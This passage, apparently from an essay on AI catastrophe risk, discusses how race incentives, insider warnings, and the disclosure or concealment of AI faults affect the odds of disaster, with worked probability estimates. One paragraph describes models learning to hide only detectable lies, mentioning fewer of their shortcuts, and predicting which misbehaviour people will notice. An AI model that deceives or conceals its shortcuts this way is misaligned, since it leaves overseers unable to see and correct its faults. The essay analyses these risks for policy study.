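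Company leaders can reassure themselves too. Bengio thinks the uncertainty makes it easy for developers to believe they will find a solution in time. Carlsmith points out that releasing one system may add very little to the risk, even if many such decisions together are disastrous. He also notes that people have often risked their lives for power, glory or scientific discovery.

Leaders may race ahead even if they fully accept the danger. Suppose a president thinks that racing carries a 10% risk of extinction and a 20% risk that the rival wins. Slowing down would cut the first risk to 2% but raise the second to 60%. If he counts extinction as a harm of 100 and the rival's victory as 25, the expected harm is 10 + 5 = 15 from racing and 2 + 15 = 17 from slowing down, so he races. He would slow down only if he thought the rival's victory was less than a fifth as bad as extinction. He would also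 have a reason to play down the risk in public, since frightened citizens might force him to slow down.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Bengio expects a rival's supremacy to seem the more concrete threat, because people have centuries of experience with war and none with rogue AI. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives the first paper's argument some experimental support. People chose between safe development and a faster but riskier option, and falling behind pushed them towards the riskier one. However, a laboratory game can't reproduce the fear of death, which the shared-fate argument relies on.

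Sharing the risk does seem to have made some insiders more candid. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging the American government to establish international safeguards that would let countries slow automated AI research together. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, replied that he thought the chance of this happening within a decade was more than 10%, and that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

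These people evidently believe they share the danger, and they have said so despite some harm to their employers. But Hubinger and most of the others are still helping to build the technology. Fear for their own lives may lead insiders to warn people about AI in general, but not to stop building it or to disclose a particular fault in their company's model. Joe Benton, another researcher who left Anthropic, said a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". Outsiders can also count only the insiders who spoke out, so they can't tell how many others kept quiet.

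### A public danger can go unaddressed

Industry leaders also gave warnings that September. Amodei urged companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk echoed him. Trump made his "hoax" remark two days after Amodei's appeal, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*. Nobody had hidden the general danger from him. Bengio had earlier worried that humanity could race towards a catastrophe that "many knew was possible" but few had made a priority.

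Carlsmith writes that "recognizing a problem is distinct from solving it" and compares AI to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at a high level in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s. Emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote in 2021. The comparison is imperfect because AI could do harm much faster and more visibly, which would make the problem harder to ignore.

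People can also respond with a remedy that only hides the problem. Carlsmith warns that penalising lies may teach a model to avoid only the detectable ones, much as Google's faulty training run led a model to mention fewer of its shortcuts. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will notice. The public could then see fewer incidents and wrongly conclude that engineers had solved the problem.

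The worked estimate's 5% chance of catastrophe after disclosure assumes a good response. If the response is poor and the chance is 15%, the total becomes 0.175 + 0.025*c*. Raising *c* from 10% to 50% then adds only one percentage point, because disclosure does so little to reduce the risk. In this example, the poor response raises the trusting forecaster's total by 4.5 points, from 13.25% to 17.75%, which is more than a fivefold increase in concealment adds.

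Carlsmith thinks the solution in principle is for countries and companies to agree not to build superintelligence until they understand far better how to do it safely. He supports the right kind of global ban, though he sees risks in a badly designed one. Such an agreement would need willing governments, and Trump's November speech against regulation suggests that the US government is unwilling. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes the speech as opposing "globalist" regulation where Bloomberg has "robust", but a global ban would fit both descriptions.

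The best reply is that disclosure at least lets other people correct a mistake. When a company hides a fault, only its own staff can fix it, and they may have the strongest reasons not to. Once the fault is public, customers can leave, courts can award damages, and legislators can act even if the president won't. Crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly, and more in cancelled orders. Carlsmith also mentions that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and that people have largely refrained from cloning humans. He thinks a frightening AI failure could similarly lead to bans that now seem out of the question.

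This reply is convincing when disclosure comes early. Each public incident gives governments another chance to respond, and they may find it harder to do nothing as evidence accumulates. The benefit would be much smaller if AI improved so fast that only months separated the first serious warning from a system nobody could stop.

### When warnings feed a race

Exaggeration can raise the risk too. Officials who overstate a rival's progress give their own companies a reason to skip safety tests. The rival hears the same claims and may hurry as well. Even a sincere warning that AI could destroy humanity might have this effect, because it also makes the technology sound powerful enough to win a war.

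*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* models states racing to build a dangerous technology that could cause a disaster harming all of them. Revealing the rivals' true capabilities can reduce or increase the danger, because states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that learn they are close have more reason to cut corners on safety. In this model, threat inflation would be worse than accurate information if it made rivals who were far apart believe they were close.

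*Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests, using another model, that a race doesn't always make the weaker side reckless. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the weaker side waits until it catches up before using a risky technology. Officials who portray a rival as a mortal enemy may weaken that restraint.

Suppose officials exaggerate a rival's progress in one in five of the cases where nobody has seen a danger in the AI itself, which are half of all cases. Suppose also that the resulting race raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 30%. This adds one percentage point to the total, a third of what the fivefold increase in concealment added in the original example. The effect could be larger, because *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing also promotes secrecy. A forecaster who raises the estimate for racing should then expect more concealment too.

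False alarms may also lead people to ignore the next warning. This is a reason for officials to report the danger accurately, including how unsure they are, rather than stay silent. They could also describe a fault in an AI system without revealing how advanced the system is, though this is difficult when the danger comes from how capable it is.
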